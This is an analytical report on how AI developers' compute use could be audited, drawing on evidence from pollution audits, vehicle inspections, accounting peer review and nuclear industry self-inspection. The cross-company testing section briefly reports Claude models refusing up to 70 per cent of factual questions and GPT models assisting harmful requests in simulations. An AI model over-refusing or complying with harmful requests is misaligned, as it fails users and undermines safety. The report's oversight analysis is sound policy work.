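The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would give embedded auditors a much bigger job. It wants the US government to slow the development of the most capable models, mainly to reduce the risk of AI taking control from humanity. Under one proposal, which it calls tentative, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable.

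For the fleet of 50,000 chips in the earlier example, 5 per cent is 21.9 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The company could still train a model above the European threshold, but a run of 10^26 operations would need another 47.5 million chip-hours, which it would have to disguise as permitted work. If it hid them all in the time reserved for customers, they would make up about 15 per cent of that time. A small random sample would very probably include some of them, but the auditor would still have to recognise them as training.

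The auditor must first confirm the size of the fleet. The rule must also state whether the shares refer to chip-hours or operations. If chips serving customers ran at half the utilisation of the others, a company that gave customers 70 per cent of its chip-hours would be giving them only 54 per cent of its operations.

The auditor also has to decide whether work for customers is genuine. A developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's own model and send it back. The computing would look like a sale but would help train the next model. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from serving customers. Auditors would have to trace where training data came from and judge whether a customer was independent or working for the developer.

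Safety research is even harder to classify, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by having auditors check whether the company published the work. A company that used the share meant for safety research to improve its models would pay for all of the work and give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do this.

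But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases, but auditors would have to ensure that the company still published any progress in capabilities. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as such progress, a judgement that the publication rule was supposed to make unnecessary. To limit the damage from mistakes, the safety share would start at about 5 per cent and rise only if the arrangement worked.

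Some of the group's other ideas would require more judgment from auditors. It suggests that developers might use only models at least nine months old for AI research, so auditors would have to decide when a newer model had helped. It would eventually prefer to limit each company's risk, for example to a 1 per cent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by several outside assessors. The group acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a government could misuse the system against a company it disliked. Limits on compute would apply equally to every leading developer, and a breach would be easier to prove.

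The AI Futures Project believes the government could begin slowing development now with little preparation, and that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their compute if penalties were harsh. Whistleblowers could plausibly expose a large training run disguised as customer service. They would be less help with borderline cases, where employees might disagree about how to classify the work. The group also recommends vetting individual auditors and agreeing on their access in advance. OpenAI announced four pilots about nine weeks after Altman's promise, and none of them covers how the company divides its compute.

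## Who chooses and pays the inspector

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded evaluators, and both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act leave developers to hire and pay their auditors. Most industries work this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Researchers have measured how this affects inspectors' findings at chemical and textile plants, car-testing stations and clothing factories.

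### How a conflict of interest changes a finding

An auditor can favour a client without lying. In the earlier example, a run crosses the 10^26 threshold if utilisation is above 38.6 per cent, and the developer reports 35 per cent. The auditor decides how many days of logs to request, whether repeated operations count, and whether hardware failures explain a gap in the figures. An auditor who would rather not find a breach can decide each point in the developer's favour and still believe that every decision was reasonable.

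Auditors most often favour a client because they fear losing it, and they have more to lose if they also sell it other services. If an auditor earns $1 million from an audit and $5 million from consulting for the same developer, a report that ends the relationship costs it six times the audit fee. The developer can also apply pressure gradually by buying less consulting, which avoids the publicity of dismissing the auditor.

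Individual assessors have interests of their own. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some assessors will come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell. An assessor who held $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if a critical finding cut the price by 1 per cent. Others may hope for a job at the developer they assess, even if nobody there has offered one.

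Evaluators that take no fee, such as METR, still depend on developers for access, and a developer can punish a harsh report by not inviting them back. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to outside evaluators.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

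The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. They needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate. The board could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity.

Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, which was hardly enough to cover all the required measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. The board distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

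Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues tested another system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an audit and a small profit.
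- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

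### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This gave Duflo and colleagues two measurements of the same pollution, one from an auditor the plant had hired and one from somebody with no stake in the result.

For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of their readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean, while only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

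Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common. Some continued, since auditors still put 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so replacing dishonest firms with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement.

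About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

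The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly above the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit. A developer might likewise leave small errors in its compute reports if a regulator punished only large ones.

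Duflo and colleagues changed all the audit rules at once, so their experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison offers some clues. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently experienced a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, possibly because they expected to be caught there too.

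The parts may also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, plants would still choose auditors known for leniency, even with back-checks. If the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over more than two years.

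Gujarat's auditors put most of their particle readings just below the limit, and regulators could look for a similar cluster in compute reports. A run reported at 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, at 91 per cent of a 10^26 threshold, would fall in the same range. But a developer may honestly stop training just below a threshold to avoid the extra duties. With fewer than 20 very large models to compare, a regulator could not tell false reports from honest ones by the pattern alone, and would have to check the individual runs.

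### Car-testing stations that compete for customers

Car inspectors also adjust their results to fit a legal limit. Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed.

New York licenses private garages to test emissions and sets the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also repair cars, which is far more profitable. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed over $2,200 of service and repairs a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that failed a car could lose a customer worth many times the price of the test.

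Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, equivalent to one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. The effect remained when they compared similar cars in the same neighbourhoods. It did not appear at stations that tested only their owners' fleets and had no customers to lose. New stations, which had to attract customers from established ones, responded most strongly to competition.

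Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates because nobody tested the cars a second time, whereas the Gujarat researchers could measure false readings directly. The comparison with fleet stations is good evidence that competition for customers caused the leniency, but it cannot be used to identify which cars passed improperly. The state also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations in 2010, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year.

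Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a working paper by Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), examines over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 per cent.

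The effect was strongest in markets that previously had only one firm. Barahona and colleagues therefore think that an additional competitor made little difference in New York because most stations there already had rivals. But Chile added competitors mainly where the number of cars had grown, rather than at random, and pass rates began to rise two quarters before the new firms opened. Barahona and colleagues believe existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes, but some other change in those markets could also have contributed.

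Barahona and colleagues recommend that governments choose a single vehicle inspection firm for each market by competitive tender, as Spain, Portugal and Ireland already do. Fathom instead wants AI verifiers to compete for clients. A sole inspector of AI developers could not lose a client to a more lenient firm. But it might serve five very powerful companies that could lobby together against renewing its contract, whereas a Chilean vehicle inspection station serves thousands of drivers who each have little influence over it. Barahona and colleagues' second proposal, to keep several inspectors but assign each customer to one of them, suits AI better, because a government could replace a bad inspector without halting inspections.

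### Factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the supplier may pay them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same large auditing company. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 per cent fewer, or about 0.6 per audit, when the supplier or its agent paid. They also reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

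Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain these results. Brands usually decided who paid, so payers were not assigned at random, but interviews gave no sign that brands based the decision on a factory's record. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so a lower count could also mean that conditions had temporarily improved.

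The effect of payment is much smaller here than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat, possibly because the auditors worked on behalf of a brand even when the supplier paid, and the brand could hire other auditors if it lost confidence in them. Each additional auditing course that a team's best-trained member had taken was also associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so four extra courses roughly matched the effect of changing who paid. If a regulator chose an independent but poorly trained inspector, the poor training could cancel out the benefit of independence.

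### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars as its consultant. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed in 2001. The consulting fees gave Andersen more to lose, but an auditor that did no consulting would also have wanted to keep such a large client, so we can't tell from this case how much each motive mattered.

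The reforms that followed dealt mainly with auditors' sale of other services, and companies continued to pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and placed auditors under a new oversight board instead of relying on accountants to review one another. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, adopted further restrictions and made companies disclose more about their auditors' other work. Three former chairmen of the commission had called for companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, according to Duflo and colleagues.

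Bond issuers pay credit rating agencies to judge how risky their bonds are. In 2008 an agreement with New York's attorney general required the agencies to take payment in advance. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee after a poor rating, but it could still choose another agency for its next bond. The bans on fees that depend on an AI audit's result, in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, have the same weakness, because a developer can still choose another auditor for its next audit.

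### A common fund for AI assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay assessors, so that developers no longer do so themselves. Leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Philanthropists could also contribute, but Koivula and Tlaie consider their support too unpredictable to rely on.

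The contributions look large enough to pay for checking compute. Six experienced inspectors could check all declared runs above the European threshold. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $6 million, less than the smallest contribution. Searching for undeclared runs and testing models for dangerous behaviour would cost much more.

If the payments were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its chips might contribute very little, however large its models were, because it records the rent as a running cost. The fund could instead charge companies according to the compute they use, but this would give them another reason to understate it. A charge on total spending on AI, including rent, would avoid both problems.

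A voluntary fund would also depend on its contributors. Assessors would not need to please a developer to earn their fees, but the fund's managers might hesitate to send a strict assessor to a company that supplied a third of their budget. A compulsory levy collected by a government would prevent companies from withdrawing. The assessors would still need a legal right to enter, since paying them from a shared fund does not oblige a developer to show them its training logs.

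### When only a few firms have the skill

Koivula and Tlaie would combine the fund with other safeguards, including rotation of assessors. Most of these safeguards reduce the number of people who can do the work. This matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where more auditors applied than the researchers could use.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost where skill is scarce |
|---|---|---|
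| Common fund or levy | The developer no longer pays its inspector | Someone must set fees high enough to attract scarce engineers |
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins work | The draw may pair a difficult case with a weaker firm |
| Rotation | Inspector and developer have less time to grow close | Each new team must learn the developer's systems |
| Ban on other work | A strict report puts less income at risk | Large consulting firms may prefer to sell consulting |
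| Cooling-off period | Inspectors cannot move straight to a developer | Engineers may refuse the job |
| Ban on shareholdings | Inspectors do not lose money from a bad finding | Recent employees may have to wait until they can sell |
| Auditor liability | A careless report becomes expensive | Small firms may be unable to buy insurance |

Each of these drawbacks might be tolerable alone, but together they could leave no choice of inspector. Suppose three firms can inspect large training runs. One sells consulting to the developer and another has just completed its maximum term, so only the third can take the job. Random assignment is then impossible, and unless a regulator sets the fee, the remaining firm can charge what it likes. The ban on other work would exclude a firm like Accenture, which helps Anthropic sell AI to businesses.

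Rotating inspectors has a mixed record. Under its old rules, Gujarat limited each firm to three years at a plant, but false readings were still common, presumably because the next firm also wanted the plant's business. Britain requires listed companies to change auditors periodically. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the people on an audit team, which would let the firm keep what it had learned about a client.

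If a compute inspection took 15 weeks and a new team needed five more to learn the developer's software, changing teams every year would add a third to the work, and changing every three years about 11 per cent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's books are complicated.

Cooling-off periods are expensive for inspectors because developers pay so well. An inspector who earned $300,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer would give up $700,000 by waiting a year. A regulator could compensate inspectors for the wait, or bar them only from the companies they had inspected. In a market of five developers, someone who had inspected one could still join any of the other four. The narrower ban would be weaker, because inspectors could still hope to please the industry as a whole, but more people would agree to become inspectors.

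An auditor would be liable only if someone could prove that its report was false and had caused harm. After a catastrophe, an auditor who had missed an understated compute figure could argue that the model, not the figure, caused the damage. Damages could also exceed a small evaluator's assets. The FRONTIER Act, which protects licensed verifiers from most such lawsuits, makes it easier to enter the market but removes a reason to be careful. A fixed fine for a careless report would be easier to insure and would not require proof of harm, but regulators would still need a way to find careless reports.

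### Back-checking a compute report

Repeating 20 per cent of inspections, the rate used in Gujarat, would take little work. With 18 large models in a year, an average of 3.6 inspections would be repeated. At 15 weeks each, that is 54 weeks of work, slightly more than one full-time job. But if there were three audit firms, each would be back-checked only about once a year, which is too few times to judge its accuracy. It would be better to use the same effort to repeat a fifth of the checks within every inspection, chosen after the auditor had finished.

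Training logs are easier to re-check than smoke and waste water. Pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check, so two honest inspectors may get different readings. A sealed log stays the same, so a second inspector can repeat the calculation months later and expect the same utilisation figure.

A back-check could miss a forged log if both inspectors relied on it, because their findings would match even though both were wrong. Gujarat's back-checkers took their own samples, so they tested the plant as well as the auditor. A back-checker of compute reports would have to collect some evidence separately, for example by getting bills directly from the cloud provider or re-running segments of the training that the first inspector had not.

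The back-checker should also have no stake in the auditor's business. Gujarat used colleges that held certificates for a different class of plant and could not compete for these audits. If three AI audit firms back-checked one another, each could win clients by discrediting a rival, or go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment. Government engineers would be better, and the work would need only a few of them.

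The formula for rewarding accuracy would also have to change. Gujarat paid auditors according to how their accuracy ranked, which made sense with dozens of audit firms. With only three, one would always come last, even if its errors were trivial. A regulator could instead pay a bonus to any firm whose utilisation figures came within, say, one percentage point of the back-check. An auditor that accepted a stated 35 per cent when the true figure was 40 would lose its bonus.

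## Competing companies as inspectors of one another

Most of the engineers who could spot a false utilisation figure work for AI developers. A regulator that cannot hire them could borrow them, for example by having Google's staff check OpenAI's compute reports and OpenAI's staff check Anthropic's. These peer inspectors would need little training and would recognise a weak excuse. But their employer would profit if the inspected company had to delay a model, and would itself be inspected the following year.

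### Three ways a competitor can fail

A peer inspector may be lenient with a rival in the hope of being treated the same way. The two companies don't have to discuss this. If each understates its utilisation and accepts the other's figure, both soon learn that neither will complain.

A peer inspector may also accuse a rival falsely or exaggerate a small error. An inspector who wanted to push an honest company over the 10^26 threshold could count operations that the chips had merely repeated, and defend this as a reading of the law. Alaga and Schuett warn of a similar abuse in *Coordinated pausing*, which proposes that all leading developers pause some of their work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. A company in the lead could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. They expect whistleblowers to make this risky, because several teams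 would probably have to take part. Whistleblowers may deter a peer inspector less, because slanting a utilisation figure might take only one engineer.

Inspectors from a competing company may misuse what they see, whatever they report. Training logs can reveal the size of a rival's model, the amount of data and the experiments that failed. Even without copying a file, an engineer who remembers that a rival used twice as much data per parameter has learned the result of research that may have cost millions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, but few supported letting developers scrutinise one another.

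### When a rival's report is reliable

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *g* be what the inspector's company gains when a report of a breach delays its rival, and *r* what it loses when the rival retaliates, for example by inspecting it harshly. If the report is false, a reviewer overturns it with probability *q*, and the inspector's company pays a penalty *F*. Silence costs nothing and gains nothing. The payoffs from reporting are:

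*true report: g − r*

*false report: g − r − qF*

A false report still earns *g* if a reviewer later overturns it, because the delay has already happened. Peer reports are reliable when telling the truth pays and lying does not:

*0 < g − r < qF*

The table sets *g* at 10 and varies the cost of retaliation.

| Retaliation, r | Payoff from a true report | What the inspector does about a real breach | What deters false reports |
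|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 | Stays silent | Fear of retaliation |
| 4 | 6 | Reports it | qF above 6 |
| 0 | 10 | Reports it | qF above 10 |

A regulator could reduce retaliation by drawing each inspection team from several companies and having the members sign the findings jointly. If a team comes from four rivals and the accused company cannot tell which of them found the breach, it may spread its retaliation evenly. Each rival's share of the harm would then fall from 15 to about 4, which is low enough to make a true report worthwhile.

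But an inspector now also gains from a false report unless *qF* exceeds 6. If reviewers overturn half of all false reports, the penalty must be more than 12. If they overturn one in ten, it must be more than 60. A regulator that protected inspectors from retaliation without back-checking their work could get false accusations instead of silence. Mixed teams might make a false accusation easier to organise, since all four companies would gain from the fifth one's delay.

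Retaliation does the most harm to a company with something to hide. A developer with accurate records can expect a harsh inspection to do little damage beyond wasting its time, so its *r* is low. Two developers that both cheat have the most to fear from each other, so they are the least likely to report each other.

The formula leaves out the misuse of secrets, because an inspector who brings a rival's methods back to their own company benefits whether or not they report a breach. That possible benefit still gives companies a reason to volunteer as inspectors and to ask for more records than they need.

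### Nuclear power companies

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another since soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up and fund. Its teams evaluate each plant and rate it from 1 (best) to 4. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), so about one in six of the people who do its work come from a company it inspects.

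INPO does not publish its ratings. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how its president showed them, company by company, to a meeting of the industry's chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to these executives' involvement and to highly critical but private reviews, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment. The executives also supervise their inspectors. INPO's board has 12 chief executives and two presidents from member companies, according to its description of itself in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

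A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years. INPO probably contributed to the rise, but it is hard to measure how much. The starting figure was low partly because owners had shut reactors to make safety changes after the accident. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) also found that reactors ran about 10 per cent better after states opened electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought the plants. Running time measures reliability, and a plant could run reliably while its inspectors missed a serious fault.

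INPO's members had an unusual reason to be strict. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if the damage at one plant exceeds its private insurance. The commentator Jack Devanney, who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the NRC, argues that the accident made companies realise they were insuring one another. He adds that insurance is nearly impossible to get without INPO membership, which is voluntary in theory. In the model's terms, companies gained from a critical report because it made an expensive accident less likely, but they gained nothing from inventing a fault, so INPO did not need a large penalty for false reports.

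The NRC also backed up INPO's work with its own inspections and the power to shut plants. The two bodies have non-binding agreements to coordinate their work, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC did not routinely rely on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests why the NRC's backing mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the owner did not solve the problems. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then gave the company's directors its assessment of their management, and the chief executive soon left.

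The nuclear companies hardly competed when they founded INPO. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by a state regulator, so a shutdown in Pennsylvania won no customers for a utility in Georgia. Competition increased from the late 1990s, when owners sold almost half the country's reactors to companies that traded in wholesale markets. INPO survived this change, which is some evidence that peer inspection can work between competitors. But one reactor supplies a small part of any regional market, so closing it does little for another owner's profits. By contrast, a six-month delay to a leading AI model could be worth a great deal to the company in second place.

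AI developers share some risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, politicians proposed rules for the whole industry, not just for OpenAI. A law could strengthen this shared interest by making all large developers pay part of the damages from an AI catastrophe. If each had to pay $1 billion, a finding that made the catastrophe one percentage point less likely would be worth $10 million to each company. Such a law would encourage true reports about dangerous models, but companies would still be tempted to delay a rival with a false one. It would also do less to encourage checks of compute reports, because an understated total is not in itself an accident.

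### Accounting firms

In the American accounting profession, much closer competitors inspected one another. From the late 1970s, firms that audited public companies belonged to a programme in which another firm examined their quality controls every three years by reviewing a sample of their audits. The reviewed firm paid for the inspection and could normally choose its reviewer.

None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls only weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Only five large firms were left by then, so each knew who had reviewed whom, and a firm that failed a competitor could expect a hard review from one of the others soon. Any of them would have lost far more by losing its reputation for sound audits than it could gain by winning a few of a disgraced rival's clients. This is the model's case in which *r* exceeds *g*, although it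 is also possible that the largest firms passed because they had the best controls.

Smaller firms did receive critical reviews. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost clients after a critical one, so clients evidently found the reviews informative. The profession had many small firms, and a reviewer might never depend on the goodwill of the firm it criticised. Leading AI developers are more like the five large firms, because there are so few of them.

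Congress ended peer review for audits of public companies in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board employs its own inspectors, funded by fees from public companies and brokers. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. In its first, limited inspections, the board found significant accounting and auditing problems at all four remaining large firms, whereas no large firm had failed a peer review in the previous quarter of a century. The contrast is striking, even though the board's findings cannot be compared directly with the old reviews because its inspectors choose many audits that look risky.

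By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year. Peer review continues for firms that audit private companies. There are too many of these firms for one public body to inspect, and a bad audit of a private company usually harms fewer people.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care is an example of an industry making promises that nobody inspected. American chemical manufacturers adopted the programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency plans. Members reported their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside audits or expel members for breaking the codes.

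*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic chemical releases by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with releases by other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their releases faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were also more likely to join. A company could use its membership to reassure the public while spending little on the program's codes.

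The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The programme may also have raised standards at non-members that copied its codes. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that competitors will shame one another into compliance. Unlike INPO's chief executives, chemical executives had no ratings from an outside team to compare. The association later made independent certification compulsory.

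### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests in simulations. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of factual tests. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

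Anthropic and OpenAI each reported faults in the other's models, and Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 had behaved at least as well as its own models in many tests. This is an encouraging sign of honesty, but the stakes were low because the models were already on sale and a bad result could not delay a launch. The testers had much the same access as paying customers, with some safeguards relaxed, and learned nothing about how the other company had trained its models. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that concern about antitrust law may limit such collaboration on unreleased systems.

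The companies' relations were also fragile. In the same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Claude's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. If Anthropic had ended that access too, a commercial dispute would have stopped the inspection, and no authority could have restored it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, could provide a more permanent setting for peer inspection. Three of its members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already exchange information to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Each has a reason to tell the truth because all three lose if the copying succeeds, much as all nuclear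 companies lose from an accident, but none has a similar reason to report its own undeclared training run.

The Frontier Model Forum has not tried to become an inspector. It warns in an issue brief that mechanisms for sharing information and reporting incidents work badly if their designers confuse the two purposes (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Its report on third-party assessments describes how an outsider might repeat a developer's tests or review its methods, but expressly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance. A compute inspection is that kind of assessment. The forum could help write a common method for calculating utilisation, since every member would have to follow it, but deciding whether a member had broken the law would be a very different job.

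### Cloud providers that are investors and rivals

Cloud companies hold many of the records that a peer inspector would ask for. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which these companies would calculate each customer's total compute, compare it with the hours billed, and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. They designed the audits to enforce possible limits on foreign customers, but a regulator could also use them to check an American developer's compute report.

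A provider that cannot measure utilisation would multiply the billed chip-hours by a default figure. The 60-day run in the earlier example would exceed the threshold with a default of 40 per cent but not with one of 35 per cent. The regulator should set the default, because the largest providers have an interest in the result.

According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and has a share of its revenue until 2030. If an adverse finding cut OpenAI's value by $1 billion, Microsoft would lose about $270 million. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies also sell computing to these developers, so they could lose a large customer as well as part of their investment.

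Cloud providers also compete with their customers. Amazon sells its own Nova models alongside those of other developers, and could gain if Anthropic had to delay a launch. If a provider would gain 10 from such a delay as a rival but lose 12 as an investor, *g* in the model would be −2, and the provider would stay silent even if it had no fear of retaliation. A provider with a smaller stake might instead be biased toward reporting. Providers could also misuse the records, since they could infer from a sudden order for 50,000 chips roughly when a competitor plans to train its next model.

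Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would deal with these conflicts by breaking up the businesses. Under a framework she released in October, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and AI companies could not hold stakes in one another. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company. Separation would make cloud providers better witnesses, but it would reorganise much of the industry, and a regulator could get most of that benefit more simply.

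The regulator could require providers to send it their raw allocation logs and bills, and do the calculation itself. A provider could then do little to favour or harm a customer without forging the records, which would be risky because the same bills appear in the customer's accounts. To catch customers that split their training between providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing platform like those banks use against fraud. If the providers ran it themselves, each would learn how much its competitors sold and to whom, so a public body should hold the data.

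None of this would help with Google, because Google is its own cloud provider and its internal bills are not outside evidence.

### What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. The information companies exchange when they inspect one another's compute reports could help them agree to produce less, especially if it included their plans, although the inspection itself is not such an agreement.

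The abandoned American reporting rule would have made companies disclose large training runs planned for the next six months. Officials could have used that information to anticipate a powerful model, and competitors who saw it could have judged how urgently they needed to act. A developer that knew none of its rivals had a large run planned could delay its own without fear of falling behind, and all of them could slow down without discussing it.

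European regulators have already punished an alliance of this kind. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that carmakers cooperating on exhaust-cleaning technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. Their engineers had legitimate reasons to meet, but the companies used the meetings to avoid competing on quality.

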